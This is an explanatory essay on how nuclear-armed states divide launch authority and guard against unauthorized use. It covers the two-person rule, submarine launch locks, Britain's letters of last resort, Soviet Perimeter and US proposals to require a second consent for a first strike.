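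The military uses the Personnel Reliability Program to keep unfit people away from nuclear weapons. Commanders review the medical, personnel and security records of people they assign to nuclear duty, keep watching them afterwards, and suspend or remove anyone whose health or conduct raises doubts. Colleagues must report problems. The program is better suited to finding one unstable or disloyal officer than to detecting a habit that many officers share, because the colleagues who should report it may be taking part. The 92 officers had presumably all passed the screening, and the cheating came to light only through an inquiry into something else.

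### Sagan on redundancy

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan used the nuclear near misses of the Cold War to test two theories. One holds that accidents are inevitable in complex and hazardous systems, because nobody can foresee every way the parts may interact. The other holds that some organizations manage great hazards with very few failures through discipline, training and backup systems. The near misses supported the first theory. Nuclear weapons had looked like an easy case for the second, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident and American leaders cared intensely about safety.

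He returned to backup systems after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make a site less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists his three reasons and tests them in a computer simulation, which supported two of the three:

- "Common-mode error": an added part can bring in a fault that defeats the whole system, as when a new guard turns out to be working for the attackers.
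- "Social shirking": each person does less because others are there to do the job.
- "Overcompensation": people who feel safer take more risks.

Each of these has a counterpart among the nuclear safeguards. The inhibit command was added so that one Minuteman crew could block another's launch, but the Fletcher committee found that the original design could leave a squadron one vote away from launching. At Minot, each group may have skipped its check partly because three other groups had the same job, although confusion about the rules would also explain it. Overcompensation resembles the Strategic Air Command's 1977 decision to let officers sleep because it was adding a lock. That change was probably worthwhile, since crews were sleeping anyway, so taking more risk after adding a safeguard doesn't always leave things worse.

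Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He accepted the warning and added that a site that hires guards in a hurry may overwork them, pay them badly or check their backgrounds less carefully. But he showed that the conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn preferred to assume that each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion, such as 15% or 5% of its previous level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job, if the guards succeed or fail independently.

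| Guards | Sagan: each loses 15 points | Bunn: each loses 15% | Bunn: each loses 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second person improves the result in every column, even Sagan's. Two people do worse than one only if each becomes less than 50% effective, which would mean losing more than a third of their effort because of the other's presence. Some experiments suggest that this can happen. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of people who inspect things in turn, reviews earlier work on monitoring automated systems. In simulated chemical plants, people checked the automation's decisions less often in teams of two than alone. In one of these experiments, the two together checked no more than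 one person did. Two aviation studies found that pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals.

Nuclear crews work under stricter discipline than volunteers in an experiment, and the rules require them to watch each other as well as the equipment. The Minuteman switches are also far enough apart that both officers must act. But the distance doesn't ensure that the second officer examines an order as carefully as he would alone, and an officer who turns his key because his partner is turning hers adds little judgment of his own.

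Bunn also pointed out that some safeguards need a larger group. A site with very few guards can't always put two people on every critical task. Russia requires three people when its guard forces handle nuclear weapons. Bunn wanted to replace arguments from first principles with evidence from mock attacks, in which the defenders use equipment like laser tag. That evidence is limited because guards who know that a test is under way are less likely to shirk.

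Backups can also hide failures in the checks they support. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, written for medical physicists, explains that when a second barrier stops an accident, people rarely notice that the first one failed, so nobody repairs it, and standards slip until several barriers fail together. If a later check at Minot had caught the warheads, the base would have avoided the scandal, but the storage crew might have kept cutting its 45-minute check short unless someone investigated.

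### What a clean record shows

The obvious reply to Sagan and Blair is that there has never been a known unauthorized nuclear detonation, or a full-scale accidental one. That record is impressive given how many chances there were. Unredacted (2013), the National Security Archive's blog, notes that the Pentagon listed 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons before 1980. Blair cites a document obtained by Schlosser that lists at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. He gives the engineers and crews some of the credit, but still finds it surprising that none of these weapons detonated at full scale.

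The absence of unauthorized detonations in about 80 years rules out a high risk but not a moderate one. Suppose such detonations happen at random at a steady average rate. At one every 27 years, the chance of a clean record from 1945 to 2026 would be about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. At one per century, the chance would be about 44%. The record is therefore consistent both with extremely reliable safeguards and with a risk high enough to make an unauthorized detonation likely within a few lifetimes.

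The record is also better evidence about accidents than about misuse. Every crash and fire tested a weapon's safety devices, and they worked dozens of times. A PAL or an enable code is really tested only when someone tries to use a weapon without permission, and there is no comparable public list of such attempts. If hardly anyone has tried, the locks do little to explain why no nuclear weapon has been used without permission.

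No Minuteman crew launched without authority in the years when crews could enable their own missiles, so the enable code can't have prevented unauthorized launches in that period. The two-crew vote may have done so, or crew screening, or the fact that very few officers want to start a nuclear war.

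## Submarines, and how other nuclear states divide authority

American missile submarines operated without an outside launch code for twenty years longer than the Minuteman force. Until October 1997 a submarine left port with everything it needed to launch, and the Navy relied on the many people required for a launch as the safeguard. A single submarine, the USS Pennsylvania, could carry 24 Trident missiles when Sagalyn (2015) reported from on board in *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war*.

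### Many hands on an American submarine

Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain who worked on weapons safety, described the launch procedure in an article for the Naval Submarine League. The order arrives as an emergency action message, like the one sent to Minuteman crews. The submarine carries a sealed authenticator in a safe under two-person control, and a value in the message must match it exactly. Before 1997 the message also had to make sense in the circumstances, which left the captain a little room for judgment.

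The captain then announced over the public address system that the release of nuclear weapons had been directed. The executive officer, who is second in command, made a similar announcement over a separate telephone circuit. The sailors who prepared the missiles had to hear both announcements before complying. Drills use different words, so nobody hears the real announcement during training.

The Navy argued for years that a lock was redundant because a launch was so complicated and involved so many people. The size of the crew makes this argument look stronger than it is, because sailors who rely on the same two announcements aren't separate checks. A sailor in the missile compartment doesn't see the order. He hears two officers report it, and if both are lying or mistaken, he will probably help them. The procedure does stop a captain who acts alone, and it makes a plot among senior officers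 harder, since someone may notice that no message came in.

### A lock for the captain's key

In 1992 a commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, reviewed the controls on all American nuclear weapons. For submarines, it proposed locking a critical part of the launch system in a safe that the crew could open only with a combination sent with the launch order. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, accepted the proposal, and President Bill Clinton later made it a presidential directive.

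According to Lyman, the commission considered the danger of a rogue crew and dismissed it. He gives two other reasons for the change. The country could accept slightly less readiness after the Cold War in return for a lower risk of nuclear war, and the lock would give a captain better grounds for believing a genuine order. Separate organizations create and distribute the authentication values and the unlock values, and only the highest commands hold both. A forger would therefore have to penetrate two systems. The lock helps positive as well as negative control, because a captain who trusts an order is less likely to hesitate.

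The engineers needed a lock that would not delay a launch or make the missiles less reliable. Crews still had to be able to fire a test missile while carrying armed ones, and to jettison a damaged missile. The lock also could not lengthen the launch message, because radio signals that reach submerged submarines carry very little information. The slowest kind carried about one bit a minute, so a twelve-digit code of about 40 bits would have taken about 40 minutes to send.

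One of the captain's keys, which a launch requires, was moved from the two-person safe, where it had been kept with the authenticators, to a new safe with two combination locks. Both locks have the same combination and either one opens the safe, so one jammed lock can't stop a launch. A team on shore sets the combination, working in two groups that each know only half of it. In a war, the crew would work out the combination from a value in the launch order.

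Lyman does not call this a PAL, because it locks neither the warheads nor the individual missiles. It is closer to the Minuteman enable code. It also depends on the safe, and the public doesn't know how long the safe would resist a crew with tools and weeks at sea.

Britain had bought the same Trident missile system, so the American lock could not affect any equipment the two navies shared. This left Britain free to do without the lock.

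### Britain's letters of last resort

UK Defence Journal reports that a British submarine commander can launch with the support of his crew and without any code from the chain of command. When the BBC drew attention to this in November 2007, the Ministry of Defence replied that PAL-type safeguards "are not relevant" to Trident because a launch takes a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007). This is essentially the US Navy's earlier argument, and it has the same weakness.

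John Gower, who commanded two submarines and later managed nuclear policy at the ministry, gives a different reason for the missing lock in *United Kingdom* (2019). He explains that Britain is so small that one devastating strike might kill everyone with authority to order a reply and destroy the means of sending the order. A lock would then keep the surviving submarine from firing, since nobody could send the code. Britain could store the code on board, but then the crew would have it.

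In any lesser emergency, the prime minister alone decides, or a minister named in advance as deputy if the prime minister is dead, but Britain divides the execution of the order thoroughly. Two authenticated operators handle the message at every stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate it, and the crew decodes it with two separate sets of cryptographic equipment. The submarine never replies, because a transmission could reveal its position. This alone would not prevent Britain from using a lock, since the submarine only has to receive a code.

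Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the captain of each missile submarine, to be opened only if the captain concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government. Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007) repeats an account by the historian Peter Hennessy, in which a captain carries out checks over several days. One of the last is whether *Today*, a morning news program on BBC radio, has gone off the air. According to Wikipedia's *Letters of last resort*, the captain of a Polaris submarine in 1983 could open the letter after only four hours without British naval broadcasts. That silence could have had causes other than a nuclear attack, so the longer checks probably reduced the chance of a mistaken strike.

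An unnamed former nuclear planner told Hennessy that a letter can give one of four instructions: join the Americans, sail to Australia, retaliate, or use your own judgment. Forces News gives a slightly different list that includes an order not to retaliate. Few people could confirm either version. The government destroys letters unopened when they are replaced. In July 2026 the ministry said it held no documents on the options, according to *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, by tompashby (2026).

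The letters resemble predelegation, except that the prime minister may already have chosen the response. The prime minister decides what should happen if Britain is destroyed, and the captain judges whether it has been. If the letter tells the captain to use his own judgment, he makes both decisions. James Acton, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk article, had heard from senior naval officers that a captain might use his own judgment even if the letter told him to retaliate.

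Captains do not have this freedom when they receive an ordinary order. Gower told reporters that a commander would not receive the information needed to judge whether a strike was legal, according to Democrat Online's *Hand on the button sub chiefs ‘not legally responsible’ for nuclear attack* (2020). He inferred that the prime minister bears the legal burden, not the captain or anyone else in the firing chain. The two officers who authenticate the order are therefore in much the same position as a Minuteman crew.

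Trust in the armed forces probably also mattered. Britain has had orderly political succession and a long tradition of military obedience to civilians. France, which according to AFP requires a code from its head of state, had less reason to trust its military. By one account, when French generals in Algeria revolted against President Charles de Gaulle in 1961, his government detonated a nuclear test device there to keep it out of their hands.

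### Soviet custody and the torpedo on B-59

The Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons under central control from the start, at first because they were so complicated. They were stored as components that specialists had to assemble (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). In the first decade the nuclear industry, not the armed forces, stored and assembled them. In 1958 a separate directorate of the defense ministry took over. Early missiles stood on duty without warheads, which the directorate's troops would have brought from storage after an order. The United States had divided custody in a similar way in the late 1940s but gave up the separation much sooner.

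The Soviet navy was an exception. A submarine can't return to a depot for its warheads, so crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes when the weapons were loaded. The rules required an order from the high command, but Soviet weapons had no PAL-like devices at the time to enforce this.

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force B-59, a Soviet diesel submarine with one nuclear torpedo, to the surface. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. By Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after consulting Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer. He then brought the submarine to the surface.

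Orlov described a consultation, but no vote and no rule requiring all three officers to consent. Many retellings add both, claiming that two officers wanted to fire and Arkhipov refused. Some other veterans of the voyage doubted that Savitsky gave the order at all. In his 1997 recollections, Arkhipov placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired what turned out to be warning shots.

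The evidence is too thin to settle what happened. Podvig notes that there are hardly any Soviet documents on nuclear incidents and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The claim that a formal rule required three officers to agree is the weakest part of the story. It is more plausible that Arkhipov helped to calm the frightened captain, Savitsky. He was well placed to do so because he held the same rank and a senior post in the brigade. If so, the B-59 incident shows the value of a second experienced person who feels free to object. It is poor evidence that a unanimity rule works, because there may not have been one.

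### Three leaders and the General Staff

In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union began keeping missiles in silos with their warheads, ready to launch. Separate custody of warheads and missiles no longer protected these weapons, so designers moved control into the communication system. They aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact.

In the resulting procedure, as Podvig describes it, the system physically can't execute a launch order in peacetime. If the early-warning system reports an attack, a duty officer sets up a conference call that is believed to include the president (in Soviet times the general secretary), the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, the military's central command. If they agree, they use portable terminals, the "nuclear briefcases", to send a preliminary command that connects the links through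 which a launch order could later pass, but doesn't launch anything. The leaders would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before deciding whether to retaliate.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, describes another division of authority. The president can issue a launch order only after the early-warning system has sent a "missile attack" signal. Before a first strike there would be no such signal, so the central command post would have to generate one by hand, on the orders of both the president and the defense minister, which would keep a president from starting a nuclear war alone.

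However, a false alarm from the early-warning system would produce the signal without the minister's help. The president would still hear the minister's advice but would no longer need his consent to launch. According to the chapter, almost nothing about this system is public, and its own description relies on a few open reports.

Other accounts disagree about how many leaders must act. Russian Life (2025) reports that the president authorizes a strike and the other two terminals must confirm it. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Showcases Nuclear Capabilities* reports that the chief of the General Staff said after an October 2025 exercise that the president sends a coded order to the defense minister, who adds his own digits, turning "153" into "153609", for example. Federation of American Scientists' undated page *Strategic Command and Control* reports that any one of the three leaders can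 authorize release.

The table shows roughly how much the difference could matter. It assumes that each leader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly ordering a launch in a given period and a 1 in 10 chance of being dead or out of reach when a real attack comes, and that all these events are independent.

| Who must act | Account | Chance of a wrongful order | Chance that a valid order is possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
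| Any one of the three | Federation of American Scientists | About 1 in 330 | 99.9% |
| President and defense minister | Jamestown Foundation | 1 in 1 million | 81% |
| All three | Russian Life | 1 in 1 billion | 73% |

The risks in the second and third rows are too optimistic, because the three leaders aren't independent. The president appoints the other two and can dismiss them, and all three would probably see the same warning data. How much protection a second or third consent adds depends on whether an appointee would refuse the president during a crisis, which outsiders can't know.

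The Federation of American Scientists' page also claims that the General Staff has direct access to the unlock and launch codes and could start an attack without political approval. This doesn't necessarily contradict the accounts of joint decisions, since the right to decide may belong to the political leaders even if the General Staff is able to launch without them. But Podvig writes that the preliminary command requires the leaders' authorization, and the sources don't resolve whether generals who controlled the equipment could issue that command themselves.

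Soviet command posts did not treat every order as binding. In the mid-1970s a malfunction automatically sent about thirty missile force command centers an order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, only one put its unit on alert, and the others recognized the error. The error was probably easier to recognize in peacetime, and the order didn't call for a launch.

### How automatic was Perimeter?

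Central control made the Soviet Union vulnerable to an attack on its leaders. Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", was one answer. It uses command rockets, which fly over the nuclear missiles and broadcast a launch order to them by radio. According to the 2001 chapter, a rocket would transmit for 20 to 50 minutes, so the order could arrive even if an attack had cut every other link.

Reports that call Perimeter automatic often fail to separate the decision to send the command rockets from the decision to launch the nuclear missiles. The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that the system would trigger launches automatically, while IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes a system that gives the choice to a person.

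| Account | Who or what sends the command rockets | What happens at the missiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Moscow Times | The system | They launch automatically |
| Meduza | The system, if it detects explosions and has lost contact with the leaders | Surviving crews carry out the strike |
| IEEE Spectrum | Whoever is on duty in a protected bunker | Not stated |
| *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* | A person at the central or a reserve command center | Silo missiles could launch without their crews |
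| Podvig | A person, as far as the evidence shows | The order goes directly to the silos |

Podvig's account of the first decision is the best supported. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would activate in a dangerous period after warning the adversary. But the idea lacked support among the leadership, and the documents show that the system never ran this way. The 2001 chapter is consistent with this account. In the original plan it describes, which was later rejected, an activated system would have launched the rockets unless someone stopped it within a set time, and officials worried that they might be unable to stop it.

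That evidence doesn't rule out a later change, and Podvig concedes that nobody outside knows how much freedom the people in the reserve command post would have. Automation at the silos may be a separate matter. If the chapter is right, the crews in the launch centers could not refuse an order from Perimeter, though submarine and bomber crews presumably could.

Perimeter therefore seems to have kept a human decision but moved it to people much lower in the hierarchy. IEEE Spectrum gives the hypothetical example of a 25-year-old junior officer choosing whether to end the world. That officer could launch only if the leaders had authorized the system in advance, sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the command post had lost contact with the leaders. These conditions make a launch by a disloyal officer in peacetime very unlikely, but after a real explosion and a failure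 of communications, there might be nobody left to check the officer's judgment.

Perimeter could also have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who expect retaliation even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. British letters of last resort may have the same effect, since a prime minister doesn't need to order a strike before an attack lands.

### Pakistan and the sharing of locks

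In Pakistan, the National Command Authority, a body of senior ministers and military chiefs created in 2000, decides on nuclear use. Pakistani officials say that no one person can order or carry out a launch, that two people, or three for some tasks, must act together, and that the weapons have coded locks of Pakistani design. Outsiders can't verify these claims. Although the prime minister chairs the authority, most analysts think the army has the greatest influence over nuclear policy, so the authority's members may be less independent than their offices suggest.

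After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials worried that extremists might obtain a Pakistani weapon and debated whether to share PALs with Pakistan. The United States had already offered other nuclear powers details of its PAL designs to help them control their own weapons. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, recounts that the United States approached the Soviet Union as early as 1971. The Soviets weren't interested and, according to Reed, relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". He thought they never had PALs, but Podvig writes that similar devices came much later.

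The case for telling other nuclear powers how the locks work is that a stolen or misused weapon endangers everyone, including the owner's rivals. The risk is also relatively small, because a country with its own bombs has less use for a stolen American one.

The objections to sharing PAL technology are stronger for Pakistan than they were for the Soviet Union. The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts Pakistan as a state without nuclear weapons and forbids the United States to help such states make them, and American lawyers worried that advice on locks might qualify as help. A detailed explanation of a PAL might also reveal something about weapon design. Pakistan feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the bomb. Press reports in 2007 said that the United States had spent nearly $100 million to help Pakistan protect its arsenal but had not provided PALs.

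American experience suggests a further objection. The generals accepted PALs partly because the locks let them disperse their weapons. Analysts long believed that Pakistan kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. If better locks led Pakistan to assemble and disperse its weapons, each one would be harder to misuse, but more of them would be exposed to theft, accident or attack. This would be the kind of overcompensation that Sagan described.

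### The failure each state feared more

The Trident missile offers the best comparison because the American and British navies both use it, but only the American navy locks up the captain's key until the submarine receives a code. Britain has one submarine on patrol at most times and no other nuclear weapons, so with such a lock, a single missing code could disable its whole deterrent. The United States has several submarines at sea, as well as bombers and land-based missiles, so it would still have a deterrent if one boat failed to receive a code. Even so, it accepted the lock only after the Soviet threat had receded, about thirty years after Kennedy ordered PALs for NATO.

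The failure each country feared more shaped its controls, but other factors mattered too. The US Navy's resistance also reflected confidence in its officers, as the Air Force's had, and the Soviet Union centralized control early largely because only specialists could assemble its bombs. The failure each country feared less remained possible. In Britain, a captain and a group of officers could in principle fire without the prime minister's authorization. In Russia, an attack that killed three leaders could leave the decision to whoever was on duty in a bunker.

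## Attempts to add a second key at the top, 1973–2026

At a Senate hearing in November 2017, Senator Tom Udall noted that Air Force rules keep any one person from launching nuclear weapons, and that the president was the only exception in the chain of command. He asked whether another official, such as the vice president, should have to approve a first strike. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, replied that what the Constitution allows the commander in chief to do is a separate question from how to keep anyone else from using the weapons without authority. The exchange appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019).

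The two-person rule addresses only Kehler's second question. A launch officer's partner is meant to stop him from using a power that belongs to the president. A president who orders a launch is using his own power, so giving someone else a second key would take away part of the authority that the launch crew's second key protects.

### Hering, Schlesinger and Milley

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. The codes in a launch message would be just as valid if the president were drunk or deluded. But the Air Force had a reason not to let crews judge the president's sanity before turning their keys, since an enemy might then doubt that the missiles would launch.

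Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had a similar worry in 1974. According to Knight-Boyle, President Richard Nixon's erratic behavior alarmed Schlesinger so much that he told military officials to get approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. Her source is a 2014 newspaper obituary, so it is unclear exactly what Schlesinger said and to whom.

General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acted on similar fears at the end of President Donald Trump's first term, especially after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. He called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him that the United States was not planning a nuclear attack. He also advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president gave a nuclear order.

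Knight-Boyle points out that nobody in the launch chain would have had to obey either man. Brian McKeon, a lawyer and former Pentagon official, told the senators in 2017 that the chain of command runs from the president to the defense secretary to the head of Strategic Command. Schlesinger was part of that chain but had no right to overrule the president. Kissinger was outside it, and so was Milley, since the chairman advises but does not command.

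Milley had also asked for less than Schlesinger, who wanted the power to approve or refuse. A request for a phone call is easier to defend, and Milley's had some practical basis. According to Gronlund and Wright in *Presidents Do Have Limits on Nuclear Use — but Need More*, the chairman oversees the Pentagon command center that would transmit a launch order. Its officers could reasonably have told him what was happening, though they did not need his consent to send the order.

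An officer who delayed a lawful order to consult either man would have risked up to five years' confinement in peacetime, or death in wartime. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, call a safeguard that depends on military disobedience without clear legal backing "both unreliable and fraught with bad constitutional and policy implications". Such a safeguard also lets unelected officials secretly take a share of the president's power.

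### What officers can check

Officers can check that an order is authentic because the president gives a code from a card that he or an aide carries. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw out his clothes with the card in a pocket, and the FBI later found it in the trash. The code shows only that the caller has the card, so it is no evidence of his state of mind or the quality of his reasons.

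Senior officers can also ask whether an order is lawful. American troops must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, and this includes nuclear orders. Kehler said the law of war requires a strike to serve a military need, distinguish military targets from civilians, and keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. He told the senators he would have refused an order he judged illegal.

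Launch crews can't apply these tests. Kehler, who served in a Minuteman launch center early in his career, said he "had no way to know" whether a target was legal and relied on his superiors to have settled that. McKeon said the system was designed to spare a 23-year-old lieutenant such a decision and leave it to the defense secretary and four-star generals. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, told Jacobson that crews had no latitude to question an order.

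Even for senior officers, the check depends on how the order arises. Gronlund and Wright describe three cases:

- The Pentagon detects an attack and asks the president for a decision. The president may have about ten minutes, and everyone involved knows that an order is coming.
- The president raises the idea and consults military leaders, who look for lawful options.
- The president consults nobody and calls the command center with an order.

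People worry most about the last case. Gronlund and Wright argue that the officers on duty would alert their superiors, who would tell the president that the order had to wait until they had judged its legality. In 2017 General John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, said that he would tell the president if an order was illegal, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options.

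Hyten's account assumes that the president would accept a refusal. Kehler told Senator Ron Johnson that he might have said he was "not ready to proceed". When Johnson asked what would happen next, Kehler said that he did not know exactly. McKeon suggested that the president could have the defense secretary order the commander to act, and could replace either of them if they still resisted. He called this "a real constitutional crisis". A refusal might therefore only delay a determined president.

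Senator Todd Young asked what standard an officer should use to decide whether a strike was proportionate. Neither Kehler nor McKeon could name one, and McKeon noted that courts seldom hear such cases. Lawyers review strike plans in advance, which helps, but a plan that is lawful in response to one kind of attack may be unlawful in response to another.

A lawful order can also be a terrible idea, particularly in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former senior official whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, was not very worried about a president going mad on an ordinary day, but he saw little protection against one who became erratic in a war. In his example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians might count as proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans, though someone would have to show that it would save them. Such estimates are hard to challenge during an attack.

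Legal review may stop even fewer orders if the president has more small weapons to choose from. Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy* describes reports that the Pentagon is revising its guidance to put more emphasis on limited nuclear options. A strike with a smaller weapon can more easily pass a test of proportionality, but it could still start a nuclear war.

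### Three proposals for a second consent

Three proposals would require someone besides the president to agree to a nuclear first strike. They focus on first use because, as Blair said, few people object to the president deciding alone after a confirmed nuclear attack.

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want Congress to hold the second key. Their Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act would forbid the government to spend money on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. The best argument for the bill is that a nuclear first strike would start a war, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Members of Congress are also elected, and the president can't dismiss them. The bill relies on Congress's control of spending. In *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, Sirota considers that control much harder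 for a president to challenge than Congress's war powers. The bill would also let officers decide a simple factual question, whether Congress has authorized the strike, instead of making a difficult judgment about proportionality.

Representative Scott Peters's Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025 would give the second key to the defense secretary, who would have to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. Certification would be faster than a vote in Congress, and the secretary is already in the chain of command, with lawyers and intelligence at hand. The act would also put into law something like the role Schlesinger improvised in 1974.

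Betts and Waxman would require two certificates, one from the defense secretary that the order is valid and one from the attorney general that it is legal. Either official could delegate the task, and neither certificate would be necessary "under conditions of enemy attack". The requirement would give officers a legal reason to wait, which neither Schlesinger nor Milley could give them. The attorney general, who works outside the Pentagon, might also notice what its planners had missed. In a version Blair described, the attorney general would also have to certify that no alternative would remove the threat, which comes close to judging whether the strike is wise.

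A president could also require a second person's consent without going through Congress. Gronlund and Wright urged President Joe Biden to have the Pentagon obtain the agreement of other designated officials before carrying out a launch order. This would avoid a fight over whether Congress may restrict the commander in chief. But the president who made the rule could presumably cancel it, perhaps during the same crisis in which he wanted to launch, and so could any successor. Knight-Boyle doubts that any president would agree to such a rule.

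### Objections to a second key

Knight-Boyle raises four main objections to giving another official a veto. The president appoints the defense secretary, so the secretary is unlikely to be an independent check. The second person might be dead or out of reach in a crisis. The two might disagree, leaving the country unable to respond to an attack. And a veto held by an unelected official may be both unconstitutional and undemocratic.

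The fear of being unable to respond to an attack is much less of an objection if the rule covers only first use. But someone then has to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether the country is under attack. The Betts and Waxman proposal protects against a president who wants to start a war, but if a false alarm convinced him that missiles were on their way, its exemption would probably apply and he could launch without either certificate.

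The Markey–Lieu bill has the opposite problem. As Sirota quotes it, a strike counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president "that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. Taken literally, this would make retaliation depend on both officials too. If either died before confirming an attack, even retaliation for a real nuclear strike would count as first use. The bill also seems to forbid a launch while enemy missiles are still in the air. That would guard against false alarms, but the United States would have to accept losing land-based missiles before it could launch them.

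A line of substitutes would help if the second person was dead or out of reach, but the rules for using them matter. Suppose each official has a 10% chance of being out of reach and, if reached, a 50% chance of refusing a wrongful order. Suppose also that they decide independently and always consent to a proper order.

| Rule | Chance of blocking a wrongful order | Chance that a proper order can go ahead |
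| --- | --- | --- |
| One named official must consent | 55% | 90% |
| Two named officials must both consent | 80% | 81% |
| Any one of three officials may consent | 17% | 99.9% |
| The first of three who can be reached decides | 50% | 99.9% |

If any of three officials may consent, the president can go from one to the next until somebody agrees. A fixed order of succession avoids this and almost removes the danger that nobody is available. But a president who can fire the first official can also move on to the next in line, so a law would have to say that a dismissal during a crisis does not transfer the power to consent. The 50% figure is only an illustration, and appointees of the same president would often make the same mistake.

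Udall's suggestion of the vice president meets some of these objections. Voters elect the vice president along with the president, and the president can't fire him. McKeon still thought it unwise to dilute the commander in chief's authority, and said that a president would nearly always consult the vice president anyway. But a president can ignore objections raised in consultation, so it is no substitute for a second key.

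The constitutional objection is strongest during a war, when the president already has authority to direct the armed forces, and weaker when the president would be starting one. McKeon himself told Senate Foreign Relations Committee members that without an attack or an imminent attack, the Constitution already requires the president to go to Congress. The difficult cases lie between these, such as when an enemy seems to be preparing to launch a missile. Knight-Boyle adds that presidents have often used force without approval from Congress, and that lawyers have argued for decades over the limits of that power.

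Some reformers would give the president more time to decide instead of requiring a second person's consent. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina proposed taking land-based missiles off alert and ending the option of launching on warning. Greg Weaver objected that Minuteman guidance systems were built to run continuously, so some might not restart, and that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert. Feaver suggested better missile defenses, though Knight-Boyle expects those to encourage rivals to build more missiles. She concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons, and sees this as a reason to abolish them.

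### The bills in 2026

Neither bill has become law. The Markey–Lieu bill dates from 2017, and its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, an opinion article, reported 26 House cosponsors, seven Senate cosponsors and no committee hearing. Markey had 13 Senate cosponsors in November 2017. Resistbot's *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, a petition supporting the bill that was online in August 2026, said the bill still had no Republican cosponsor in either chamber.

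Party loyalty is only part of the reason. Blair said in 2018 that some Democrats also had doubts because they thought uncertainty about when the United States might use nuclear weapons helped deter enemies. At the 2017 hearing, Senator Marco Rubio cited the 1991 Gulf War, when fear of a nuclear reply may have kept Iraq from using chemical or biological weapons. All three witnesses agreed that such ambiguity was still useful. A law requiring a public vote before first use would remove much of that ambiguity.

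Rubio also argued that voters decide whom to trust with this power when they elect a president. But in a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority.

### Keeping the decision in human hands

Governments have found it easier to agree that a machine should not make the decision. In November 2024, Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and included no way to verify compliance.

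In September 2026 Lieu and Markey asked Trump to use his coming meeting with Xi to obtain a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself," they wrote, a principle they said already governs American policy. A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, an early step toward a law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

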